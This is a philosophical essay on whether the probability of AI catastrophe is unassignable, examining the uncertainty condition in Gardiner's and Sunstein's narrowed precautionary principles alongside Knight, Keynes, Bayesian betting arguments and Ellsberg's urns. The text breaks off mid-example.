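# Do Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Count as Unassignable? The Uncertainty Condition in Narrowed Precautionary Principles

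## Precautionary principles that apply only when probabilities are missing

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will occur. People support such rules partly because they regret how past hazards were regulated. For example, officials long disregarded the chance that asbestos causes lung disease because no one had established the causal link, and by the time scientists did, much of the damage could no longer be prevented.

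The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations document, bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread Conference went further. They held that precautions should be taken whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that the activity's proponents should carry the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents both as standard examples among many interpretations. Some people now think that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and legal scholars have begun to ask whether a precautionary principle should govern it. One family of these principles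 would apply only if no one can assign the catastrophe a usable probability.

Narrowed precautionary principles grew out of a problem with the unrestricted version. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against every uncertain harm forbids everything, including the precautions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives the example of genetically modified food, where aggressive regulation removes a feared danger but may also remove a cheap source of nutrition for very poor people. A regulator who must prevent any harm that science has not ruled out can therefore neither allow the crop nor ban it.

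A narrowed precautionary principle calls for guarding against the worst case only when certain conditions hold, including that a catastrophe is possible and that probabilities are unavailable or too insecure to use. The második requirement, called the uncertainty condition, makes the principle stricter than the Rio Declaration's. If scientists lack full certainty about a harm but can still give it a probability of 2%, the Rio wording applies, but a principle with an uncertainty condition does not.

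### Risk, uncertainty and maximin

Decision theorists sort choices by how much the chooser knows. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, the chooser can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under ignorance, the chooser cannot even list all the outcomes. The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line between roulette and matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

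Writers disagree about how much information about probabilities must be missing. Sunstein reserves Knightian uncertainty for cases where no probabilities are available, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts cases where the available probabilities are partial or imprecise. Bounded uncertainty and deep uncertainty fall between full knowledge and none. In bounded uncertainty, the chooser knows only that a probability falls between two limits. In deep uncertainty, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right models or probabilities.

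When probabilities are known, the usual method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Without probabilities, this sum can't be calculated. Maximin is a rule for that situation, and it tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who follows it needs only a ranking of the outcomes from better to worse, and disregards everything except each option's worst outcome.

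Maximin can go badly wrong when probabilities are available. In an example from the encyclopedia, one option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is better, 6 rather than 5. But if the chooser learns that the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the expected values are 6.99 for the first option and 14.9 for the second, and sticking with maximin would be absurd.

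In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Stephen Gardiner (2006) describes a choice in which maximin looks much better. Under option A, a person receives either $100 or a bullet. Under option B, the person receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than a bullet, and most people would agree. Their agreement depends on not being told the probabilities. If, as Sunstein supposes in discussing the example, A were 99.99999% likely to yield the $100 and B 99.99999% likely to yield the slap, A might well be the better choice.

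### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book first published in 1971, imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place in it they will occupy. He argued that maximin is a sensible guide for them, and he was careful to add that it is a poor guide in general. His case rests on three features of their situation:

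- They cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are at least extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little, if at all, for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could hardly accept.

The imagined choosers, for instance, would not risk their basic liberties for greater economic advantage, and a society built on maximizing total welfare might permit serfdom. The three features support one another. Choosers who care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum give up little by insisting on it, and having that minimum matters a lot when the alternatives could be intolerable. Without trustworthy probabilities, nobody can show that the intolerable outcome is too unlikely to worry about. Rawls treats these features as matters of degree and thinks the case for maximin is strongest when all three are present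 to the highest degree.

Gardiner turned these features into a principle for public policy, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which society should take precautions to avoid the worst case when the features hold. He also required that the outcomes considered be realistic, so that only credible threats count. Without this requirement, people could demand protection from any disaster they can imagine, because critics can't dismiss a far-fetched disaster as improbable when probabilities are missing.

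Gardiner's everyday example of the principle is buying insurance, and his main public example is climate change. The complexity of the climate system makes the size, distribution and timing of the damage uncertain; the damage may be catastrophic; and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, is said to be manageable for the world economy. He thought a reasonable case could also be made for applying the principle to genetically modified crops. Sunstein remarks that this last example now looks badly out of date, which shows how quickly a catastrophe can stop seeming credible.

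The uncertainty condition in Gardiner's principle is looser than Knight's definition. It holds if knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or "at best extremely insecure". The condition can therefore hold even when someone has published a probability, if too little evidence supports it.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precaution is a collection of separate practices, suited to different stages of dealing with a dilemma, and that no single decision rule captures them. If that is right, Gardiner's principle would not apply where the uncertainty condition isn't met, but other reasons for caution would be unaffected.

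### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein had meanwhile proposed two narrowed principles, which treat probabilities differently from Gardiner's and from each other. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases it on the distinction between risk and uncertainty and on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that politicians may delay without justification when precautions have immediate costs and benefits in the distant future.

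Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty concerns missing probabilities. The complaint that people underrate expected value presupposes a probability, since an expected value is a loss multiplied by a probability. The point about political delay holds whether or not a probability is available. A regulator could thus invoke the Catastrophic Harm principle against a danger with a known probability of 1% by arguing that voters and officials take such dangers too lightly. The uncertainty condition applies when the regulator wants to go further and use maximin.

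The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle concerns harms that nobody can undo. Sunstein argues that when regulators lack information about how large and how likely such a harm is, they should give something up now to keep open the possibility of preventing it later. He borrows the idea from finance, where investors pay today for an option, which is the right to make or decline a trade in the future. Similarly, a government might accept a delay in damming a valley with a rare species in it, because it can still build the dam next year but cannot bring the species back once the valley is flooded.

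Here the lack of information is a reason to wait, and waiting is worthwhile only if better information may arrive. The argument therefore holds even when probabilities can be assigned. A planner who puts the chance of losing the species at 10% has the same reason to wait, provided that further study could change the estimate enough to change the decision. Someone who rejects Knightian uncertainty altogether can therefore still accept the Irreversible Harm principle for AI, and showing that the probability of AI catastrophe can be assigned would not refute it. The principle is still limited because, as Sunstein warns, irreversible harms sometimes lie on all sides of a problem and regulation may itself cause them.

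### Why missing probabilities are not enough

The uncertainty condition is necessary for Gardiner's principle and for any argument that moves from missing probabilities to maximin. An old objection to Rawls from economics is that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, and another has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which hardly anyone would want. Sunstein replies that the objection brings in probabilities that the chooser, by stipulation, does not have. This reply works only where probabilities really are missing, which is why the condition is necessary.

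Missing probabilities alone do not justify following maximin, however, as an example from Rawls shows. One option yields either 0 or n, where n is any positive whole number, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/n, is more than 0. When n is 2, the chooser gives up a possible 2 to be sure of at least a half, which may be reasonable. When n is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls grants that following maximin becomes irrational at some point as n grows. The chooser's ignorance of the probabilities is the same throughout, and only the size of the forgone gain changes.

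Other decision rules besides maximin also work without probabilities. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, describes a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might be useless because the lake will die regardless. Hansson assigns a value of −5 to the harm the iron does to land animals that drink the water, and −12 to the death of the lake.

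| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

A chooser who follows maximin does nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding iron is −17. A chooser who follows minimax regret adds the iron. Regret is the gap between what the chooser gets in a scenario and the best that any option would have delivered in that scenario, and minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks maximin is the properly precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

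The case for applying Gardiner's principle to AI is also weakest on forgone benefits. The principle applies only if society cares little for the gains it gives up, and Sunstein doubts that this is true of AI. He argues that eliminating the worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also worries that the principle is trivial. If a dollar buys protection from a possible catastrophe, everyone will pay it without needing a principle. Where protection is expensive, the "care little for the gains" condition fails and the principle does not apply. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise a similar objection to Gardiner's own favorite case. They accept that climate change could bring extreme catastrophe and that its probability is unknown, but deny that society can avoid it at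 relatively low cost. They point out that nobody knows in enough detail what a decarbonized global energy system would look like, and that some of the measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

The economist Jonathan Aldred saves the condition by interpreting it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On this reading, the condition could hold even if the benefits of AI were enormous, as long as extinction is a loss of that kind. This removes the triviality but creates another problem, because a society may face many possible catastrophes at once. Sunstein imagines a society with ten or more potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and as many others that are merely very bad, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If it spends whatever it takes on the first group, it may have nothing left for the very likely harms in the second.

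### AI as a candidate case

These disputes over gains matter to Gardiner's principle only if the uncertainty condition holds. If regulators had a trustworthy probability of AI catastrophe, the principle would not apply, and they could weigh the gains against the danger in the ordinary way. Sunstein's 2024 article treats AI as a serious candidate for meeting this condition. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He says people who derive probabilities from observed frequencies cannot answer, and he sees no basis for an answer from those who work with degrees of belief either. An article on the legal website Lawfare is more confident, calling AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a precautionary strategy based on maximin.

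Yet Sunstein also holds that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" and that regulators can usually find at least a range of probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. But he describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists. His rhetorical question about the next 50 years still needs an answer, because the uncertainty condition holds for AI catastrophe only if no one can assign it a probability secure enough to act on.

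## What "unassignable" can mean

A person who calls the probability of AI catastrophe unassignable could be making any of five claims:

1. Nobody can state a number. No one is able to give a probability for the event.
2. No number has an objective basis. No one can derive a probability from the frequency of similar events or from a tested model of how such events come about.
3. The evidence fits more than one number. People who reason correctly from all the available evidence can still hold different probabilities.
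4. The numbers are too insecure to act on. People can state probabilities, but too little supports them for a decision maker to rely on them in the decision at hand.
5. The parties cannot agree on a number. The people who have to decide together hold different probabilities and have no way to settle the difference.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two doctors might agree that a patient with a newly discovered disease has a 70% chance of recovery, but if neither has seen another case, their number has no objective basis. Two gamblers might be unable to agree on the probability of an outcome on the next spin of a roulette wheel because one of them believes in lucky streaks, even though that probability has an excellent objective basis.

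The first claim is false of AI, since researchers and forecasters give probabilities of AI catastrophe when surveyed. It is also false of nearly everything else, because a person can put a number on any event if pressed. For this reason the economist Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The serious dispute about AI therefore concerns the other four claims.

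### Knight and Keynes

Knight meant something weaker than the first claim, although the modern definition of Knightian uncertainty, that no one can assign probabilities, sounds like that claim. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three kinds of probability judgment. People can calculate some probabilities from general principles, such as the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. They can find others by counting. An insurer cannot tell whether a particular building will burn down, but knows roughly what share of similar buildings will. Knight called the third kind "estimates", for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

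His example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The decision is so unlike any other that there are too few similar cases to tabulate. Knight strongly emphasizes that the manufacturer still judges how likely the expansion is to succeed, and probably also how far to trust that judgment. The manufacturer expresses the judgment as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and, according to Knight, regards it as he would any other probability.

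Knight was therefore making the second claim, that no number has an objective basis. He proposed "objective probability" and "subjective probability" as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. Someone who gives AI extinction a subjective probability of 10% still faces uncertainty in Knight's sense.

It is less clear that Knight's distinction can support a special rule for catastrophes. He drew it to explain why businesses make profits. Champagne makers lose some bottles to bursting, but the share that bursts hardly changes, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labor. A manufacturer enlarging a factory can't do this, and Knight thought profit was the income of people who bear this kind of uncertainty. His theory depends on whether someone can group many cases so that the losses even out. Knight wrote that when only a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether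 the uncertainty is measurable. He added that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as completely isolated, except perhaps when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. Human extinction would be such a case for everyone at once. Anyone who infers maximin from Knightian uncertainty about AI therefore needs an argument that Knight did not supply.

Knight also regarded uniqueness as a matter of degree. Nothing is absolutely unlike everything else, so people can always find a class of similar cases if they interpret similarity loosely enough. For AI, they might count earlier technologies that people feared, or species that declined after a more capable one arrived. These two classes would probably give very different numbers, and it is hard to see what would make either the right one. Knight mentions that people can also look at how often the same person's judgments have been right,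 which is the idea behind scoring forecasters.

Keynes held a similar view. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article replying to critics of his book, he sorted events by how uncertain they are. He ranked life expectancy as slightly uncertain and the weather as moderately uncertain, placing both between roulette and the price of copper. He counted the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention as fully uncertain. Of such matters he wrote, "We simply do not know." This sentence comes from the 1937 article, although Sunstein dates it to 1921, the year of Knight's book.

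Keynes's complaint was the lack of a scientific basis, so he too was making the second claim. He thought people still behave as if they had calculated, because they have to act. According to Keynes, they assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that market prices already reflect what will happen, and copy the opinion of the majority. He expected these habits to collapse without warning because they rest on so little knowledge. A regulator who adopted the average answer from a survey on AI risk, with no other reason to trust it, would be copying the majority in the same way.

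In his earlier work on the logic of probability, Keynes had gone further and made the third claim in an extreme form. He thought that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not, less likely, or exactly as likely as not. On this view, the evidence sometimes does not even rank the possibilities, and more careful reasoning from the same evidence would not help.

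### Rawls, Gardiner and Sunstein

Gardiner's uncertainty condition belongs with the fourth claim, since "extremely insecure" knowledge of the likelihoods is enough to meet it. He took the wording almost unchanged from Rawls. Maximin disregards likelihoods, so Rawls reasoned that anyone who follows it needs a reason for "sharply discounting estimates" of them, which is possible only if there are estimates to discount.

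Rawls also thought that how secure a probability estimate must be depends on the kind of decision. He thought people should distrust shaky calculations of probability "unless there is no other way out", especially when they must justify a fundamental decision to others. A gambler can reasonably stake her own money on a hunch, but a government that permits or forbids a technology on behalf of millions of people needs an estimate it can defend to them. The same estimate could therefore be secure enough for the gambler but not for the government. Rawls does not explain what counts as having no other way out, but his wording allows people to use a shaky estimate if the alternatives are worse.

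The choosers in Rawls's thought experiment know much less than his condition requires. They have no basis for calculating probabilities and cannot even list the circumstances they might face, so they are in a state of ignorance as well as uncertainty. For this reason Rawls speaks only of "a relation" between his principles and maximin. He also stipulates that his choosers interpret probability objectively. He mentions an alternative in which they follow the principle of insufficient reason and treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favor any of them. Rawls can rule this out because he is designing the situation, but AI regulators are in a real one, and someone who wants them to ignore subjective probabilities has to give them a reason.

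Sunstein uses the modern definition of Knightian uncertainty, but his arguments support the second claim. He accepts that people's choices can reveal subjective probabilities, but says uncertainty is the absence of objective ones. These may be absent because the event is new or unrepeatable, because the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee, or because the relevant factors are too numerous and too hard to identify in advance. All of these causes seem to apply to AI. They explain why no one has a frequency or a tested model, but Sunstein would need a further argument to show that no one should act on the estimates that remain.

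In 2003, the policy researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined deep uncertainty as covering either a lack of knowledge or a lack of agreement. Lack of agreement is the fifth claim. Other writers use the term without reference to disagreement. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, connects it with uncertainties that nobody can resolve, whether because of missing data, measurement error or unreliable sources. A statement that AI involves deep uncertainty could therefore mean that nobody knows the probability, or only that people disagree about it.

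### Five cases

The table applies the five claims to five events. The asteroid case is a strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe this century, and the AI case is human extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Nobody can state a number | No number has an objective basis | The evidence fits more than one number | The numbers are too insecure to act on | The parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
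| Roulette | No | No | No | No | No |
| Asteroid strike | No | No | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Urn of 250 balls | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Norway in the year 3000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI extinction by 2100 | No | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Yes, at present |

Roulette probabilities are easy to assign. On a wheel with 37 pockets, each number has a probability of 1/37, and anyone can check this by watching the wheel for a few days.

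Neither an asteroid nor a machine has ever wiped out humanity, so if the lack of a precedent made a probability unassignable, both probabilities would be unassignable. But scientists can date the craters that asteroids have left, and astronomers can track the larger asteroids and calculate their orbits with well-tested physics. These methods limit the probability to a range, though they don't give an exact figure. There is no comparable record of advanced AI systems escaping human control and killing everyone, and no one has tested a model of how that would happen against results.

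Sunstein's example is an urn containing 250 balls, each blue or green, in a proportion he refuses to disclose. A player who draws a blue ball receives $1,000, and a player who draws a green one pays $1,000. There are 251 possible proportions, from no blue balls to 250, and if the player treats them all as equally likely, the probability of drawing blue is one half. Sunstein thinks this assumption is arbitrary, because a player with no reason to favor one proportion also has no reason to believe they are all equally likely.

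Knight had discussed nearly the same urn, with red and black balls. He admitted that someone who knew only that the urn held both colors would have to bet as if the chances were equal. But he argued that this differs from a coin toss, because people know that nothing favors heads over tails, whereas they merely don't know of anything that favors red over black. Knight and Sunstein would thus agree that a probability of one half has no objective basis here, but disagree about whether the player should act on it.

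Even if Knight is right about the urn, his answer doesn't carry over to AI. The player knows nothing that distinguishes the two colors, so it seems natural to give them equal probabilities. Extinction and survival lack this symmetry. Treating them as equally likely gives a 50% chance of extinction, but dividing survival into nine kinds and treating all ten outcomes as equally likely gives 10%. The principle of insufficient reason doesn't settle how many kinds of survival to count.

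The social theorist Jon Elster gives the example of whether Norway will be a democracy or a dictatorship in the year 3000. He grants that a political scientist could be persuaded to state a probability, but asks whether anyone would even contemplate acting on it. Probably nobody would. No democracy has lasted close to a thousand years, and Norway may not exist by 3000, in which case the two outcomes do not cover all the possibilities.

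Elster's example is persuasive partly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Hardly any decision today depends on how Norway will be governed in the year 3000, so people lose little by ignoring the political scientist's number. But children alive today could live to see 2100, and governments have to choose a policy on AI, even if it is to do nothing. The example shows that a probability can be stated and still be worthless, but it leaves open whether the probabilities given for AI catastrophe are worthless too.

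Under Gardiner's principle, whether a probability counts as unassignable depends on the column on insecurity, and the neighboring columns are relevant as evidence of insecurity. A missing objective basis is a reason to distrust a number, but not always a sufficient one. Knight's manufacturer has no frequencies to consult but still acts on an estimate, and businesses run by people with good judgment survive by doing so. Disagreement is also imperfect evidence. A gambler's belief in lucky streaks gives nobody a reason to doubt that the probability is 1/37. And everyone who looks at Sunstein's urn might agree on one half only because they are equally ignorant.

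### Bounded and pure uncertainty

The third claim comes in degrees, because evidence that fits more than one probability may still exclude many others. Sunstein describes a continuum. At one end, a regulator knows that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2%, which is so nearly exact that the situation is practically one of risk. At the other end, the regulator knows only that it lies between 1% and 99%, which is close to what he calls pure Knightian uncertainty. Bounded uncertainty refers to the cases in between.

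Limits on a probability can be useful even when they are somewhat far apart. In one of Sunstein's examples, a hazard has between a 1 in 40,000 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of harming each of 10 million people. A regulator can then expect it to harm between 250 and 500 people, which is enough information for many decisions.

A regulator who knows more than the upper and lower limits of a probability may no longer face bounded uncertainty. Suppose the limits are 10% and 20%. If the regulator also knew that every value between them was equally likely, they could average those values to get a single probability of 15%.

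In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, the legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword reserve their precautionary rule for the far end of the continuum. They call this extreme uncertainty, in which regulators can say only that the probability of harm is more than 0 and less than 1. They also describe it as being neither certain that a technology will cause the harm nor certain that it won't. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because a regulator who puts the probability at 2% is not certain either way but can say much more than that it lies between 0 and 1.

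Only the stricter description amounts to pure uncertainty, and few events meet it. Sunstein's tentative example is that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. Human extinction from AI by 2100 is a doubtful candidate, because anyone who thinks humanity will more likely than not survive until then has placed the probability below 50% and so is not purely uncertain about it. That judgment may be poor, and a range whose limits rest on poor evidence is as unreliable as a single number based on poor evidence.

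Sunstein measures uncertainty by the distance between the limits, which can be misleading when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a regulator knew only that the probability of AI extinction was between 0.0001% and 1%. The limits are less than one percentage point apart, so on Sunstein's continuum this looks close to risk. But the upper limit is 10,000 times the lower one. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths could be from 8,000 to 80 million, and an expensive precaution could be justified at the higher figure but not at the lower one.

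## The argument that a probability always exists

Many economists and statisticians think the uncertainty condition can never hold. They are Bayesians, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief and expect people to revise it as evidence comes in. Their reply to narrowed precautionary principles runs as follows:

1. A rational person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent, and they obey the other axioms that Savage proposed for choice under uncertainty.
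2. Preferences of this kind fix a unique probability for every event.
3. A rational person therefore has a probability for AI catastrophe, and she should act on it.
4. So a rational person never lacks probabilities, and the uncertainty condition never holds.

If this argument works, Gardiner's principle applies to no hazard, not even climate change. According to the argument, a rational person already has a probability for each hazard, whether or not anyone has asked her for it. This is a much stronger claim than that people can name a number when pressed.

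### Beliefs as bets

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by how far she is willing to act on it. He associated a probability of 1/3 with the kind of belief that would lead to a bet at 2 to 1. Someone who stakes $1 to win $2 breaks even on average if she wins one time in three, so if she accepts those odds and refuses anything worse, her probability is 1/3.

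The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached much the same view without knowing of Ramsey's work. He imagined a ticket that pays S dollars if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If a person is indifferent between the ticket and P dollars, her probability for the event is P divided by S. For example, if she values a $100 ticket on rain tomorrow at $20, her probability of rain is 20%. De Finetti opened his main treatise with the claim that "probability does not exist", because he did not think this number measured anything outside the person's mind.

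On this account, one-off events are no harder to assign probabilities to than repeated ones. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that de Finetti justified probabilities by the coherence of a person's beliefs, so they do not require a series of similar events. He thought every event was unique, including each toss of a coin. A person can therefore set a price for a bet on an AI catastrophe, even though an insurer has no past ones to count.

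Savage turned these ideas into a general theory of rational choice in a 1954 book. His first axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive, where transitive means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under another axiom, the sure-thing principle, if two options pay the same amount in some circumstance, the size of that payment should not affect the choice between them. A further axiom requires that the size of a prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on to win it.

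Suppose a forecaster can choose between two bets that each pay $1,000, one if an AI disaster happens by 2050 and the other if a wheel with a known share of red lands on red. She prefers the disaster bet when the wheel is 5% red and the wheel bet when it is 30% red. If her preferences are complete, she must switch at some point as the share of red rises from 5% to 30%, and the share at that point is her probability of a disaster. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all his axioms chooses exactly as if she gave each event a single probability and then maximized expected value.

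Friedman rejected Knight's distinction on the basis of this result. In a 1976 textbook he wrote, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

### The threat of a sure loss

The best-known argument that rational people must have probabilities is that an opponent could otherwise sell them bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone pays 0.30 for a bet that returns 1 if an AI catastrophe occurs, and 0.80 for a bet that returns 1 if it does not. They have paid 1.10 and will get back 1, so they lose 0.10 either way.

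| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the bet on catastrophe | 1 | 0 |
| Return on the bet against it | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of both bets | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She loses 0.10 whatever happens. Prices that add up to less than 1 also guarantee a loss if she is willing to sell at them. If she values the two bets at 0.30 and 0.60, an opponent can buy both from her for 0.90 and collect 1. The prices must therefore add up to exactly 1, as the probabilities of an event and its opposite do. De Finetti showed that a person avoids sure losses if and only if all her prices obey the laws of probability.

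The proof restricts how the prices of bets relate to each other but doesn't determine what those prices should be. A person who values the bets at 0.30 and 0.70 is safe from a sure loss, and so is one who values them at 0.0001 and 0.9999.

The proof also assumes that a person has one price for each bet, at which she would either buy or sell. Currency dealers and used-car dealers do not behave like this. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith pointed out that someone willing to bet on an event at one price need not be willing to bet against it at a slightly higher price. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, an article on de Finetti's less familiar Italian writings, describes how he and Savage responded.

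Suppose an agent will buy a bet that pays 1 if there is a catastrophe for 0.05 or less, will sell it for 0.30 or more, and declines to trade at prices in between. Selling the bet at 0.30 is equivalent to buying the opposite bet at 0.70, since either way she gains 0.30 if there is no catastrophe and loses 0.70 if there is. She will therefore pay at most 0.75 for the two bets together, and they are certain to return 1. If an opponent sells her the bet at 0.05 and buys it back at 0.30, she gains 0.25 whether or not there is a catastrophe.

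No combination of trades can guarantee her a loss either. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.20, a bet on it is worth 0.20, so she gains on average both when she buys it for 0.05 and when she sells it for 0.30. The same holds for any other probability between her two prices. Trades that gain on average cannot lose in every outcome, so she is immune to sure losses even though no single number represents her belief. To derive a single probability, the Bayesian has to add the requirement that her buying and selling prices be equal.

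De Finetti ensured this by imagining a person who is "obliged to evaluate" the exchange. But in a joint 1962 paper, he and Savage regretted giving the impression that a reasonable person must always be ready to bet. They accepted that an insurance firm may keep to the fields it knows, and that people may refuse to bet on subjects they feel incompetent to judge.

They still thought ranges were a poor remedy for vagueness, because an agent who is too unsure to choose a single number now has to choose two, and it seems odd to be exact about the limits of one's own vagueness. This is a fair complaint about any particular pair of limits, but it does not favor a single number. Someone who can't decide whether her lower limit is 0.05 or 0.06 can use 0.05 and lose only a few opportunities to trade, whereas a single price obliges her to take one side of every bet.

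Subjectivists have also pointed to the insurance market at Lloyd's of London, whose underwriters were reportedly ready to insure against the capture of the Loch Ness Monster. Keynes argued in 1921 that such policies prove less than people suppose. An underwriter who charges $5,000 to cover a loss of $100,000 presumably believes that the probability of the loss is below 5%. But she could charge the same premium if she thought the probability was 0.1%, or if she had no belief more exact than "below 5%".

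### A bet that nobody can collect

Bets are an especially bad way to measure beliefs about extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless even to someone who is sure this will happen, because she won't be alive to collect. She could also sell such tickets for a cent each without worrying about having to pay. Someone who thought extinction impossible would set the same prices.

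Paying in advance solves part of the problem. Someone who expects extinction can accept $100 today and promise to repay $200 in 2050 if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, this is a fair deal for a person who thinks extinction by then is 50% likely. But someone who is short of money might take it without fearing extinction at all, so her acceptance is weak evidence of her beliefs.

A catastrophe that leaves survivors raises a milder form of the same difficulty. Suppose one person puts its probability at 20% and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her afterward. Another puts it at 11% and expects a dollar to keep its value. Both will spend their money only when the outcome is known. To the first person, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth 0.2 × $50, or $10. Each dollar she holds is worth 0.2 × $0.50 + 0.8 × $1, or $0.90, so she will pay up to about $11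 for the ticket. The second person will also pay up to $11, so their bets are identical even though the first thinks catastrophe nearly twice as likely.

Savage's theorem therefore picks out a unique probability only if a prize is worth the same to a person whatever happens. This assumption is harmless for rain but false for extinction. A Bayesian can answer that a person may believe extinction is 10% likely even if no bet would reveal it, just as a room has a temperature even if the thermometer is faulty. That may be so, but the original argument was supposed to prove that every rational person has an exact probability by deriving it from their choices. Without suitable choices, the Bayesian is only asserting that the probability exists.

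### Incomplete preferences

The forecaster had to switch from one bet to the other at an exact share of red only because her preferences were complete. She might instead prefer to bet on the disaster when the wheel is 5% red, prefer to bet on the wheel when it is 30% red, and have no settled preference in between.

This differs from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between betting on the disaster and betting on a wheel that is 15% red, adding $10 to the wheel's prize would make her choose the wheel. If adding $10 to either prize doesn't lead her to prefer that bet, she hasn't ranked the two options at all, even as equal.

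The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought that, like other axioms, it was inaccurate as a description of real people, but that unlike them it was also hard to accept as a standard for ideal ones. Truman Bewley later used incomplete preferences to formalize Knight's uncertainty. In his account, a person keeps to the status quo unless every probability she considers reasonable favors a change.

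Bayesians have two good answers. One is that gaps in a person's preferences can cost her money. The forecaster might exchange a $1,000 ticket on the disaster for a $1,000 ticket on the wheel, since she prefers neither, and then exchange the wheel ticket for a $990 ticket on the disaster. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse version of the ticket she started with. She can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. She then has the inconvenience of keeping track of her past choices, but she doesn't need a probability.

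The other answer is that people have to decide anyway. A government will either restrict an AI system or allow it, and de Finetti and Savage thought that making a decision resolves any earlier indecision. But a single decision reveals very little about what probability, if any, the government assigns to catastrophe. If restricting the system is worthwhile only when that probability is above 3%, a government that allows it behaves like one whose probability is below 3%. Its actual probability could be 2% or one in a million, or it could have chosen at random.

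Savage himself doubted that people can always remove imprecision from their judgments. In a letter to de Finetti, which they printed in their paper, he wrote that this claim was "not in harmony with my experience and introspection", and he gave the probability of a war in the near future as an example.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for cases in which reasonable people violate Savage's axioms and stand by their choices even after someone points out the violation. He described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The proportion in urn I is unknown, and urn II holds 50 of each color. A player wins $100 if she draws the color she bet on.

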